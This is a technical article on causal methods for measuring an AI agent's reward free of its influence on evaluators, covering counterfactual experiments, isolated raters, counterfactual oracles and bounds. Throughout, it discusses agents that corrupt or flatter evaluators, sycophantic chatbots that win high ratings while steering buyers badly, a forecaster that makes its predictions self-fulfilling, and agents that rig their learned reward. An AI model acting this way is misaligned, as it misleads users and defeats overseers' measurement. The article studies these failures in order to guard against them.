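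Counterfactual randomization therefore can't reveal both Θ₀ and Θ₁ in the same episode, and the earlier question about single episodes remains unanswered. The experimenter can measure an episode's untouched reward only by deciding beforehand to give the evaluator A=0.

Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it by some sequence of physical actions. To check this, one lists the responses of interest and everything they depend on, working back through the causal diagram to the variables the experimenter sets. If the experimenter can randomize every arrow in the diagram separately, the distribution is realizable exactly when no variable appears in the list under two different conditions. In the one-step example, the list for S₁ and Θ₀ contains only those two, so their joint distribution is realizable.

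Most experimenters can't control every arrow, so the paper's CTF-REALIZE algorithm also takes a list of the randomizations that are possible. It does the following:

1. It selects a new case and goes through the variables in causal order.
2. For each variable, it works out which values the later mechanisms need to receive. If one mechanism needs two different values, or needs a randomization that isn't available, it returns FAIL.
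3. It carries out the randomizations. If a random value isn't the one needed, it discards the case and starts again with a new one.
4. It reads off the responses of interest and returns them as one sample.

In the running example, the algorithm keeps only the quarter of episodes in which the task's coin gives A=1 and the evaluator's coin gives A=0. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that if it returns FAIL, no other sequence of the available actions would produce a sample.

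### Why the draft still causes trouble

In the earlier coin example, the action affects a draft W, which affects both the program and the reviewer. S₁ depends on W₁, and Θ₀ depends on W₀. The list therefore contains W under both actions, so the distribution isn't realizable. The algorithm fails at the mechanism that writes the draft, because that mechanism would have to receive A=1 for the program and A=0 for the reviewer.

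If the diagram left out the draft, A would appear to affect S and Θ directly, and the problem would seem to disappear. Raghavan and Bareinboim warn against this omission. If the action in fact works through a shared intermediate step, the experimenter can't carry out the separate randomizations that the simpler diagram seems to allow.

The experimenter can still show the reviewer a different draft from the one that leads to the program, but has to choose which draft to show. The untouched reward requires the draft that A=0 would have produced in that same episode. If the experimenter instead runs the agent again under A=0 and shows the reviewer the new draft, the result is the policy baseline with a fresh draw, which is 0.75 in both coin models.

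### Nothing beyond these experiments is identifiable

A quantity can sometimes be worked out even when it can't be sampled directly. In the one-step example with independent noises, separate trials of the two actions were enough. So we can ask whether some combination of counterfactual experiments would also determine the untouched reward in the draft example.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that if a counterfactual distribution isn't realizable even when the experimenter can randomize every arrow separately, then it can't be identified from all the realizable data combined. The theorem is non-parametric, meaning it assumes a causal diagram but nothing about the form of the functions in it.

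The proof uses a new identification algorithm, CTFIDU+, which also accepts data from counterfactual randomization, unlike the CTFID algorithm described earlier. It takes a causal diagram, a counterfactual question and a list of the available datasets, each labelled with the actions that produced it. Like CTFID, it adds the variables that the responses depend on and splits the question into factors according to shared hidden causes. It then splits each dataset in the same way and tries to derive each factor of the question from a factor of a dataset. If it can derive them all, it combines them into a formula. Otherwise, it returns FAIL. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that CTFIDU+ is complete for this kind of data.

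In the one-step example with a hidden common cause, the algorithm needs P(S₁=s and Θ₀=θ). CTFID fails, but CTFIDU+ succeeds if the data include episodes in which the task received A=1 and the evaluator received A=0. In the draft example, the algorithm needs a factor that contains both W₀ and W₁, because two copies of one variable share their noise and can't be separated. Each case passes through each mechanism only once, so no dataset has such a factor. The same argument applies to any unrealizable distribution, whatever the diagram.

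The two coin models confirm this directly. Every episode has only one draft, so no choice of actions or drafts for the different mechanisms produces a difference between the models, and the average untouched reward can still be anything from 0.5 to 1. (Such data can narrow the possible range for some other unidentifiable quantities.)

Raghavan and Bareinboim present their work on realizability as a reply to critics, such as Dawid, who call counterfactuals untestable. In the one-step example, the reply succeeds for S₁ and Θ₀, which an experimenter can observe together. For W₀ and W₁, however, their theorem supports Dawid's objection.

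### What developers can do about delayed effects

The theorem applies to the path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues use over several time steps, where the state after the first action corresponds to the draft. No experiment of the kinds described here can supply the missing joint distribution, however finely the experimenter controls what people see. Developers need to make an assumption about how the state responds to different actions, or change the system or the question.

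One way to change the system is to divide the intermediate step. Suppose the draft consists of code, which determines whether the program works, and comments, which affect how strict the reviewer is. If the agent writes them separately, the experimenter can have it write the code under A=1 and the comments under A=0. S₁ then depends on the code under A=1 and Θ₀ on the comments under A=0, so neither part of the draft appears twice in the list. But if the agent bases the comments on the code, or the reviewer's standards also depend on the code, the code has to take two values, which is the original problem.

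The developers could also ask a simpler question, which is what reward the program would earn from a reviewer who had read a particular standard draft. They can answer it with an experiment because they set the reviewer's draft directly, so the draft-writing mechanism only has to run under A=1. The result depends on the draft they choose. In the coin example, the average reward is 0.5 with a rough standard draft and 1 with a polished one.

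Software may also let developers avoid the assumption that a case can pass through each mechanism only once. If the agent writes the draft without human input, developers can restore its saved state and replay the same random numbers under both actions, as in a simulator. They could then use one draft for the program and show the other to the reviewer. The answer would depend on the code in the same way as in a simulator. Everything else that affects the draft would also have to stay the same, which is unlikely if the agent consults a person while writing.

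### Using counterfactual experiments to make decisions

Counterfactual data can also help an agent choose better actions. In a simulation by Raghavan and Bareinboim, a social media user wants to stay within a daily time limit, while the platform exploits habits that the user isn't aware of. Each evening, the user chooses between a phone and a computer. Following their inclination keeps them within the limit 65% of the time, and choosing at random raises this to 70%. If they note their inclination and then pick the device that works best for it, they succeed 75% of the time. They reach 80% by also logging in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear, then choosing a device based on both their inclination and the advertisements.

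Park and Lee extend this approach to larger causal systems. In their counterfactual bandits, an action can send different values of a variable to different mechanisms, but only in ways the experimenter can carry out. They reduce the number of combinations an agent has to try by using the causal diagram to remove choices that are equivalent to others or can't do better, while keeping at least one optimal action.

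Their agent maximises the reward it receives, which would be the wrong aim in the running example. In the earlier table, sending A=1 to both the task and the evaluator earns the most reward, 0.88, because it corrupts the evaluator. The designers should therefore set the evaluator's input to A=0 themselves, rather than letting the agent choose it, and compare the agent's actions only by their effect on the task.

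### Splitting the action into components

Robins and colleagues propose splitting the action into components that a future trial could set separately. In the running example, one component, A_S, could be rewriting the program, and the other, A_Θ, could be rewriting the tests. In the existing data, the agent always does both or neither. With the split, we can ask what the average reward would be in a trial with A_S=1 and A_Θ=0. This is an ordinary question about an intervention, so it avoids counterfactuals about conflicting conditions, such as how the evaluator would have responded to another action.

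Such an experiment requires that the action's two components, A_S and A_Θ, reproduce the original action when combined. For medical treatments, *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) states that setting both components to the same value must give each patient the same outcomes as the original treatment with that value. Estimating the untouched reward also requires that A_S affect only the task and A_Θ only the evaluator.

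To predict the result before anyone runs the new trial, the designers need a further assumption, which *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) calls the dismissible components condition. In the running example, it means roughly that, once we know the task result, knowing A_S adds no information about the evaluator. If the condition holds, the prediction from the existing trials is 0.68. Unrecorded common causes can violate the condition, and the existing data can't verify it, but a trial that sets the components separately can test it.

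The overlap model illustrates such a test. Among episodes where the task succeeds, the evaluator is lax in 20% when both components are 0 and in a third when A_S=1 and A_Θ=0. The condition is therefore false, and the prediction of 0.68 is wrong. But the average reward in the new trial is still well defined, and running the trial would show that it is 0.60.

In the running example, this trial has the same steps as counterfactual randomization, with the program from A=1 and the tests from A=0. The approaches differ more when it is unclear how to separate an action's effects. Robins and colleagues' approach requires the designers to name the components and say how someone could set them separately. Their question is not definite until they can describe such a trial.

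Finding components that isolate a single path can be difficult. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) discusses knee surgery that may affect an outcome partly by changing how fast patients walk. The quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are separate components of the treatment, but both probably affect walking speed, so varying them separately doesn't isolate the path through walking speed. Similarly, an agent's tone and the substance of its answer may both change how a rater judges its work.

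In the draft example, splitting the action doesn't help if every component works through the same draft. If the agent writes code and comments separately, a trial can combine code from A=1 with comments written in the style of A=0. When the comments describe the code, the reviewer will partly respond to the A=1 code, so the trial's reward isn't the untouched reward as defined here. Some designers might still prefer the trial's reward, because it removes the persuasive style while letting the reviewer react to what the agent built.

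## What can held-out feedback supply, and how much of it is needed?

Developers often can't show a rater one action while the task receives another, but they can keep some raters away from the agent. There are three main ways to collect such held-out feedback:

- run the safe policy in some episodes and observe the evaluator there
- let the agent act, record the results, and have an isolated evaluator score the record
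- hide the agent's output in randomly chosen episodes, and count feedback only from those episodes.

Designers can learn from safe-policy episodes how often evaluators are lax when the agent leaves them alone, but these episodes contain no work done under A=1. To score that work, the designers also need to know the scoring rule R(S;Θ), unless an isolated evaluator judges the work directly.

### Why an isolated evaluator always gives 0.68

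Suppose isolated evaluators are lax 20% of the time, the same rate as evaluators under the safe policy. Under A=1, the work succeeds with probability 0.6, and 20% of the failures pass because the evaluator is lax, so the average score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

An isolated evaluator's score is 0.68 in all three models because, as with a fresh draw of Θ₀, the evaluator's laxness is unrelated to the circumstances in which the work failed. This score matches the true average if the noises are independent, but the true average is 0.60 in the overlap model and 0.80 in the no-overlap model.

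Matching evaluators to episodes by recorded traits can help with this, but collecting more scores won't. In the earlier example with experts and other users, the developers can recover the true average of 0.70 by sending each expert's results to another expert and each non-expert's results to another non-expert.

### An independent draw as the goal

Medical statisticians use the same substitute when they study how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as how regularly patients take their pills. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, compares two ways of defining this effect. The natural version gives each patient the value of the intermediate variable that they would have had under the other treatment. The interventional version instead draws a value at random from the distribution of those values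 among patients with the same recorded traits, independently of everything else about the patient. Sending recorded work to an isolated evaluator is a practical way to make such a draw.

Miles proves that the two versions agree if the treatment and the intermediate variable don't interact on average, meaning that changing the variable has the same average effect under either treatment. For example, if the reward were S + Θ, the average untouched reward would be 0.8 in all three models. The reward in the running example does have an interaction, because a lax evaluator affects the reward only when the task fails.

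Without such a condition, an interventional effect can be nonzero even if the variable transmits no effect in any individual case. Suppose half of all users bring easy tasks that always succeed, and the rest bring hard tasks that always fail. A=1 makes the first group lax and leaves the second group strict. This changes nobody's reward, because the lax users would have approved their finished tasks anyway. But if each task is scored by an evaluator drawn at random from the users under A=1, the evaluator is lax half the time and the average reward is 0.75. Drawing from the users under A=0, who are all strict, gives an average of 0.5, so the interventional effect of tampering is 0.25.

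Scores from independent draws also aren't comparable with ordinary rewards. In coin model I, where the action changes nothing, the observed reward averages 0.5, but a fresh reviewer gives an average of 0.75. A designer who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that the action affected the reviewer. To compare two actions, the designer needs scores from isolated evaluators for both.

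*Recanting twins* (Vo, Williams and colleagues, 2024) moves the random draw to an earlier point, replacing the recanting witness with an independent draw from its distribution, called its twin. In the draft example, the reviewer would read a fresh draft instead of the one that led to the program. Unlike the usual interventional effects, the resulting path effects add up to the total effect and satisfy suitable versions of the no-effect criterion. They match the natural effects if there is no recanting witness, but otherwise they measure something different, and the untouched reward remains unidentified.

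The substitute may still be what a designer wants. Miles points out that an interventional effect compares two policies that someone could in principle carry out. Here, the policy is to let the agent work and then have a randomly chosen, uninfluenced evaluator judge the result. This makes sense for a program that many strangers will use, but less sense for a personal letter, because the person who asked for the letter is also the right judge of it, and the traits that made it hard to write may affect their opinion of it.

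### When the record persuades the evaluator

Isolating the evaluators doesn't help if the output itself influences them. Suppose the record includes a flattering summary that makes 70% of readers lax. The isolated evaluators then give an average of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, the same observed reward that the designers were trying to correct. Removing the summary would restore the 0.68. But in written advice, the persuasive passages may be part of the work, and there may be no neutral version to show.

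Outsiders may also lack information that the original evaluator had. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) examined how people rated recorded conversations they had not taken part in. Their separate ratings of many qualities reflected a single overall impression. Such ratings may be a poor substitute for a participant's own judgement of qualities such as trust or rapport.

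Some clinical trials allow a direct comparison of more and less isolated evaluators, because they use both assessors who know which treatment each patient received and assessors who don't. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, includes a study that compared the two within the same trials, on subjective outcomes measured on a scale. Assessors who knew the treatment reported a benefit 0.2 standard deviations larger (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.4). Knowing the treatment was enough to change their judgements, even though no agent was trying to influence them.

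### How much influence changes ratings

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. One chatbot had trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. (A language model supplied the ratings for training.)

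| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, although one chatbot led people to much worse purchases. Ratings given after the outcome reveal the difference because the buyer no longer relies on the chatbot for the facts. The simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues use in training have the same advantage. They come from a world model that doesn't depend on the chatbot's output, so even an inaccurate model gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive. But the later rating still comes from the person who talked to the chatbot, so it isn't an untouched reward. It corrects for false beliefs about the product but wouldn't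 correct for a lasting change in what the person wants.

Two other studies show that people may give high ratings to answers that influence them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who used a sycophantic model gave higher ratings for quality and trust than those who used a non-sycophantic one. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person, by 28% in an experiment with a hypothetical chat and 10% in one with a live chat. Because the two groups read different answers, the higher ratings could reflect a change in participants' standards or a preference for agreeable answers.

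*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when the user seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is partly because expressions of regret were one of the signs used to find these cases. How the same users would have rated other answers is unknown. To measure the effect of influence alone, researchers would need to randomize people's exposure to the agent and then have the exposed and unexposed groups rate the same work.

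### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The design with hidden output comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their counterfactual oracle is a system that answers questions about the future without gaining from the effects of its answers. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about a quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the true value of F and pays a reward that is highest when o is accurate, such as −(F − o)².
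3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle gets the most reward by answering E[F | erasure], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from manipulating readers, because people read its answers only when its reward is already fixed at zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, and the reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer.

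Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, the profits are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. If people read it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in episodes where the prediction was erased before anyone read it. The error did not fall to zero in published episodes, where perfect predictions of the profits without publication would still have a mean squared error of about 19. A predictor rewarded for accuracy in published episodes could remove that error by inflating its predictions until the resulting profits matched them. For the company that would have earned 6, it would predict 10.5, and the company would then earn 10.5.

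The method needs a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate, and the outcome being asked about must still occur in erased episodes. For example, if the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment after an erasure. The developers also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

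Hiding the agent's output from the evaluator can let developers learn both S₁ and Θ₀ from the same episode, which isolated evaluators can't provide. In an erased episode of the running example, the agent has done its work under A=1, but the episode's own evaluator hasn't seen it. The developers can run the hidden program in a sealed environment to find S₁. They can also ask the evaluator to judge a program they know is faulty, which a lax evaluator will pass. This test reveals Θ₀ if an evaluator that hasn't seen the agent's work is in the same state as it would be under the safe policy. Applying the scoring rule to S₁ and Θ₀ then gives the correct averages of 0.60, 0.68 and 0.80 in the three models. This is a form of counterfactual randomization, and it likewise fails if the evaluator has to take part in the work.

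*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the model it uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers, but the prediction then depends on how well the model represents a world where nobody reads the oracle's answers.

### Making the reward function independent of the agent

An agent that learns its reward function from feedback may also try to influence what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues define two safeguards. A learning process is unriggable if the agent expects the same average reward function whatever policy it follows. Uninfluenceable learning, described earlier, is stricter. It requires the probability of a reward function R after a history h to be

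P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ, but not which reward function goes with each μ.

Their example of an agent that asks a parent about its career shows the difference. If the parents always agree, the agent learns the same thing from either one, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the agent knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, both answers are equally likely whichever parent the agent asks, so the process is unriggable, but the choice of parent still affects the answer when the parents disagree.

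In the simulation with independent answers, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. It scores 5.2 by the reward function it learns but 2.45 by the mother's. The counterfactual agent, which uses the answer the mother would give, scores 5.0. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an agent that will play White or Black in a chess game, depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can switch the reward from its own win to its opponent's. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

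The policy counterfactual, the default-policy method from *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prevents this kind of influence. The agent infers the starting state from its actual history, predicts what the default policy would have led to from that state, and uses that prediction to choose its reward function. In one example, a robot gives out wristbands at a concert and later earns rewards for serving alcohol to people who wear them, so it learns to give everyone a wristband. If the reward instead depends on whether the customer would have received a wristband had the robot always checked identification, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The default policy doesn't have to perform well; always checking would earn the robot an average of −1.

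The method assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities of its environment, including how each starting state leads to later events. This assumption is mild in the wristband example, because a customer's age fully determines the result of a check, but it is much stronger in the running example. If the starting state contains all the noise, then after a failed task under A=1, the agent would calculate that the evaluator would have been lax under A=0 with probability 0 in the overlap model, 0.2 with independent noises, and 0.5 in the no-overlap model.

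All three calculations are uninfluenceable, and safe-policy episodes and isolated evaluators can't show which is right.

### When held-out feedback carries over

Developers can use held-out feedback for the agent's ordinary episodes only if the two groups of evaluators come from the same population. If every held-out evaluator in the earlier example were an expert, only 10% would be lax, and the estimate would be 0.64 instead of the correct 0.70. The simplest protection is to assign evaluators to the groups at random.

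The agent's influence also mustn't spill over from one group to the other. Suppose a quarter of the held-out evaluators pick up lax habits from colleagues who use the agent and become lax 70% of the time. The held-out group is then lax 32.5% of the time, and if the noises are independent, the estimate rises from 0.68 to 0.73. Developers can reduce this risk by assigning whole teams, rather than individuals, to each group.

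Evaluators' standards may also drift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They used only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes that called both answers bad averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. At that rate, six-month-old held-out feedback would be too lenient by current standards, understating this share by about 10 points.

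The same voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rise as AI improves. If so, other AI systems may change the judgments even of people who have never used a particular agent, and no held-out group can be completely isolated from AI.

Choices between answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues also used votes on other unchanged models to estimate each month's drift and subtract it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Developers could do the same by having held-out evaluators regularly judge a fixed set of reference answers. The agent's own users shouldn't supply this correction, because their ratings of the reference answers would reflect both general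 drift and the agent's influence.

### How many episodes are needed

For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average reward and n is the number of independent episodes. The worst case is p = 0.5. A margin of 0.02 then requires

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400.

Estimating the difference in reward between two actions to within 0.02 takes about 4,800 held-out episodes for each action. If the developers hold out 1% of episodes, they need 240,000 episodes in total. Halving the margin to 0.01 would quadruple both numbers.

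These figures assume that the ratings are independent, but ratings from one person tend to be similar. If each rater judges 20 episodes and the correlation between two ratings by the same rater is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 7,000. Using more raters, with fewer episodes each, would reduce this number.

### Using logs instead

Developers may already have logs from an agent that sometimes took the safe action. Using these logs to evaluate or learn a different policy is called off-policy learning, and it requires enough safe behaviour in the logs. If the agent took the safe action 10% of the time, independently at each step, a sequence of five safe actions would appear with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 episodes on average. Collecting 2,400 such sequences would take about 240 million episodes. If the developers instead ran the safe policy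 for the whole episode in 1% of episodes, they would have about 1,000 sequences after 100,000 episodes.

Importance weighting extends inverse propensity weighting to whole sequences of actions. It multiplies each episode's reward by the probability of its actions under the safe policy, divided by their probability under the policy that produced the logs. For a safe policy with fixed actions, a fully safe sequence gets a weight of 100,000 and every other sequence gets zero. The estimate is right on average, but 37% of logs with 100,000 episodes would contain no fully safe sequence, and the estimate from those logs would be zero.

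As in the correction for missing ratings, doubly robust estimation adds a model, here m(X), which predicts the reward of the safe action from the recorded facts X. For a single step, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ [m(X_i) + 1(A_i=0) × (R_i − m(X_i)) / e(X_i)],

where N is the number of episodes, e(X) is the probability that the logged agent took the safe action, and 1(A_i=0) is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. The first term predicts the safe reward for every episode. The second uses the episodes with safe actions to correct the predictions.

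In the running example, suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.60 for everyone, but the safe policy earns 0.52. If the agent took the safe action in 100 of 1,000 episodes, the rewards in those 100 are on average 0.08 below the prediction. Dividing these errors by 0.1, the probability of the safe action, and averaging over all 1,000 episodes gives a correction of −0.08 and an estimate of 0.52. If the developers wrongly believed that this probability, e, was 0.2, the correction would be only −0.04. But if the model had correctly predicted 0.52, the errors would average zero and the wrong value of e would not bias the estimate. Only the model or e has to be right, but a hidden factor that affects both the agent's choice and the reward would still bias the estimate.

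Over several steps, the method corrects the predictions for each step using episodes that were safe up to that point. In the five-step example, 100,000 episodes include about 10,000 with a safe first action, 1,000 with two safe actions, and so on down to one with five. The logs can therefore barely correct the predictions for the last steps. If the agent never took the safe action on some type of task, e is zero for that type, and the logs can't correct the model's predictions for it.

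## What can be said when the untouched reward is not identifiable?

Data that can't identify the untouched reward can usually still rule out some values. In partial identification, the designers report the range of values allowed by all the causal models consistent with their data and assumptions. The range is called tight, or sharp, if no narrower range would be valid. Unlike a margin of error, it reflects more than a limited sample, so collecting more episodes of the same kind won't shrink it to a single value.

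### The range for the average

In the running example, ordinary trials leave one term unknown, P(S₁=1 and Θ₀=1). Two events can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, they also have to overlap by at least the excess. For any events X and Y,

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y)).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the unknown term lies between 0 and 0.2. The average untouched reward is 0.8 minus this term, so it lies between 0.6 and 0.8. This range is tight because the overlap and no-overlap models reach its two endpoints.

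The lower end of the range equals the success rate under A=1, since finished work earns 1 from any evaluator. The width of the range depends on how often the evaluator is lax when the agent leaves it alone. If that happened in 2% of episodes instead of 20%, the range would be 0.60 to 0.62, and hidden causes would have little effect on the answer.

Recorded facts about each episode can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed this for related quantities. In the earlier example with two types of task, the candidate action succeeds on familiar tasks with probability 0.9 and the evaluator under A=0 is lax with probability 0.3, so success and laxness must coincide at least 20% of the time. On other tasks the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, so success and laxness may never coincide. Averaging the two types gives an overlap between 0.1 and 0.2,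 and an untouched reward between 0.6 and 0.7. In the other example, recording who is an expert would leave the range at 0.6 to 0.8, because in both groups the two probabilities add up to no more than 1 and laxness is the rarer event.

### The range for a single episode

Suppose the experimenter randomized A, and an episode with A=1 earned a reward of 1. The average rewards are 0.88 under A=1 and 0.52 under A=0, so the reward would be 1 under both in at least 0.88 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.40 of all episodes and at most 0.52. Dividing these bounds by 0.88, the share of episodes that earn a reward of 1 under A=1, gives a probability between 0.45 and 0.59 that this episode would also have earned 1 under A=0.

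Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive tight limits of this kind. They usually ask the opposite question, how likely it is that the outcome would not have occurred without the action. Here that probability is between 0.41 and 0.55, so reward data can't show whether the action was more likely than not necessary for the reward. Courts have often assigned legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubles a risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious, because without confounding, a doubled risk guarantees a probability of at least one half that the exposure was necessary. The candidate action doesn't meet the rule, since it multiplies the chance of a reward by only 1.7.

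These limits are for the whole reward, which also depends on the work that would have been produced under A=0. To isolate the evaluator, the designers can ask how likely it is that an evaluator that passed a failed task under A=1 would also have been lax under A=0. This probability is between 0 and 0.29 if the noises of S and Θ are independent, but could be as high as 0.71 if they are not. The task fails and the evaluator is lax in 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 of A=1 episodes, and these could include every episode in which the evaluator would have been lax under A=0, which make up 0.2 of the total, so the upper limit is 0.2/0.28 ≈ 0.71.

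An episode from logs in which the agent chose its own action is harder to judge. The trial averages alone leave the probability that A=0 would also have earned 1 anywhere between 0 and 1, because the agent may choose A=1 in unusual episodes. The logs alone don't narrow that range either, but Tian and Pearl show that combining the two sources can. In the earlier logs, subtraction showed that A=0 would have earned an average of 0.44 in the episodes where the agent chose A=1. If A=1 earned an average of 0.90 in those episodes, both rewards would be 1 in a fraction of them between 0.34 and 0.44. Dividing by 0.90 gives a probability between 0.38 and 0.49 that A=0 would also have earned 1 when A=1 did.

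### Computing ranges in larger systems

Balke and Pearl (2013) give a general method in *Counterfactual Probabilities*. In their example, Bob attends 90% of the parties that Ann attends and misses 90% of those she misses. Both are absent tonight, and we want to know the chance that Bob would have come if Ann had. If illness explains his exceptions, the chance is probably 90%. If the exceptions instead happen when he is angry and does the opposite of what Ann does, he would certainly have come, because his absence shows that he isn't angry tonight.

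For a yes-or-no action and outcome, every case belongs to one of four response types: the outcome occurs always, never, only with the action, or only without it. Nobody can observe a case's type, but the data restrict how common each type is. A computer can search the mixes of types that fit the data for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability. When the restrictions and the counterfactual probability are both linear in the unknown type probabilities, this search is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. For Bob, the range is 0.89 to 1.

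In the running example, S and Θ have four types each, so there are 16 combinations. The trials determine the distribution of S and Θ under each action, and the program gives the range of 0.6 to 0.8 derived above. Assumptions add further constraints to the program. If both S and Θ respond monotonically to the action, seven of the 16 combinations have probability zero, and the range narrows to 0.60 to 0.72, as found earlier.

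Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extend this to any causal diagram whose recorded variables have finitely many values. They prove that each hidden cause can be replaced by one with finitely many states without losing any possible counterfactual distribution. If several independent hidden causes interact, their probabilities multiply, and the linear program becomes a polynomial program, which can take exponentially long to solve.

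Zhang and colleagues therefore also propose a sampling method. It starts from a prior distribution over models, then alternates between drawing the hidden state of every recorded case and drawing model parameters that fit those states. Each draw gives a value for the counterfactual. With unlimited data, and a prior that gives every possible value some weight, the range of the draws converges to the tight range.

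They tested the method on four problems. When the quantity was identifiable, the draws concentrated at the true value. One problem used data adapted from a large stroke trial, with health scored from 0 to 3. The true average under aspirin alone was 1.34, and the method gave an interval of 0.44 to 2.32, compared with 0.31 to 2.87 from an older method. In another problem, which combined logs with experiments and which no earlier method could handle, the interval was 0.49 to 0.85 and the true value was 0.64.

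Only the ends of such an interval are informative. Any clustering of the draws near a value inside it comes from the prior. In the coin example, no experiment provides evidence about how often A=1 flips the draft, so the draws would reproduce the designers' prior beliefs about it.

### What counterfactual experiments add

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that adding a new kind of data can never widen a tight range. In the one-step example, showing the evaluator a different action reduces the range to a point. When such experiments cannot identify the answer, their data may still narrow the range. Raghavan and Bareinboim's formulas cover a single past case where a hidden cause may affect both the choice and the outcome. The extra data come from recording the agent's intended action before overruling it, as in the casino example.

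With only two actions, this extra experiment does not narrow the range of 0.38 to 0.49 above, because subtraction already supplied the 0.44. Raghavan and Bareinboim's formula for logs and ordinary trials leaves out that subtraction and would return 0 to 1 here, which makes the experiment look more useful than it is. With three or more actions, subtraction no longer gives a single answer, and the experiment can help. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated the speeding-ticket system with three car colours and 10,000 samples from each kind of experiment. The counterfactual data clearly narrowed the interval for the single-case question. For an average of the same form as the untouched reward, the interval shrank to the true value of 0.686.

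### Ranges over many steps

The number of response types grows very quickly in a sequential problem. A Markov decision process with 10 states and 4 actions has 10⁴⁰ of them for each step. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) avoid the search by proving formulas for the ranges. They take a recorded path through the states and ask where each step might have led under a different action. When the recorded action and the alternative cannot lead to any of the same states, the formula is the calculation that gave 0.45 to 0.59 above.

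When the sets overlap, Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, which Gumbel-max models satisfy. The other, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual world, and not observing a possible outcome can't make it more likely. In their small example, a next state with an ordinary probability of 0.6 was possible in the observed step but didn't occur, yet the Gumbel-max model raises its counterfactual probability to 0.65. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1 with no assumptions, but must be 0.6 with both.

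They then compute the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all transition probabilities in these ranges. The table gives the average width of the ranges, excluding transitions that are certainly impossible, and each policy's worst-case total reward, averaged over 100 recorded paths. In GridWorld, a lower p makes the agent's moves less predictable.

| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
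|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
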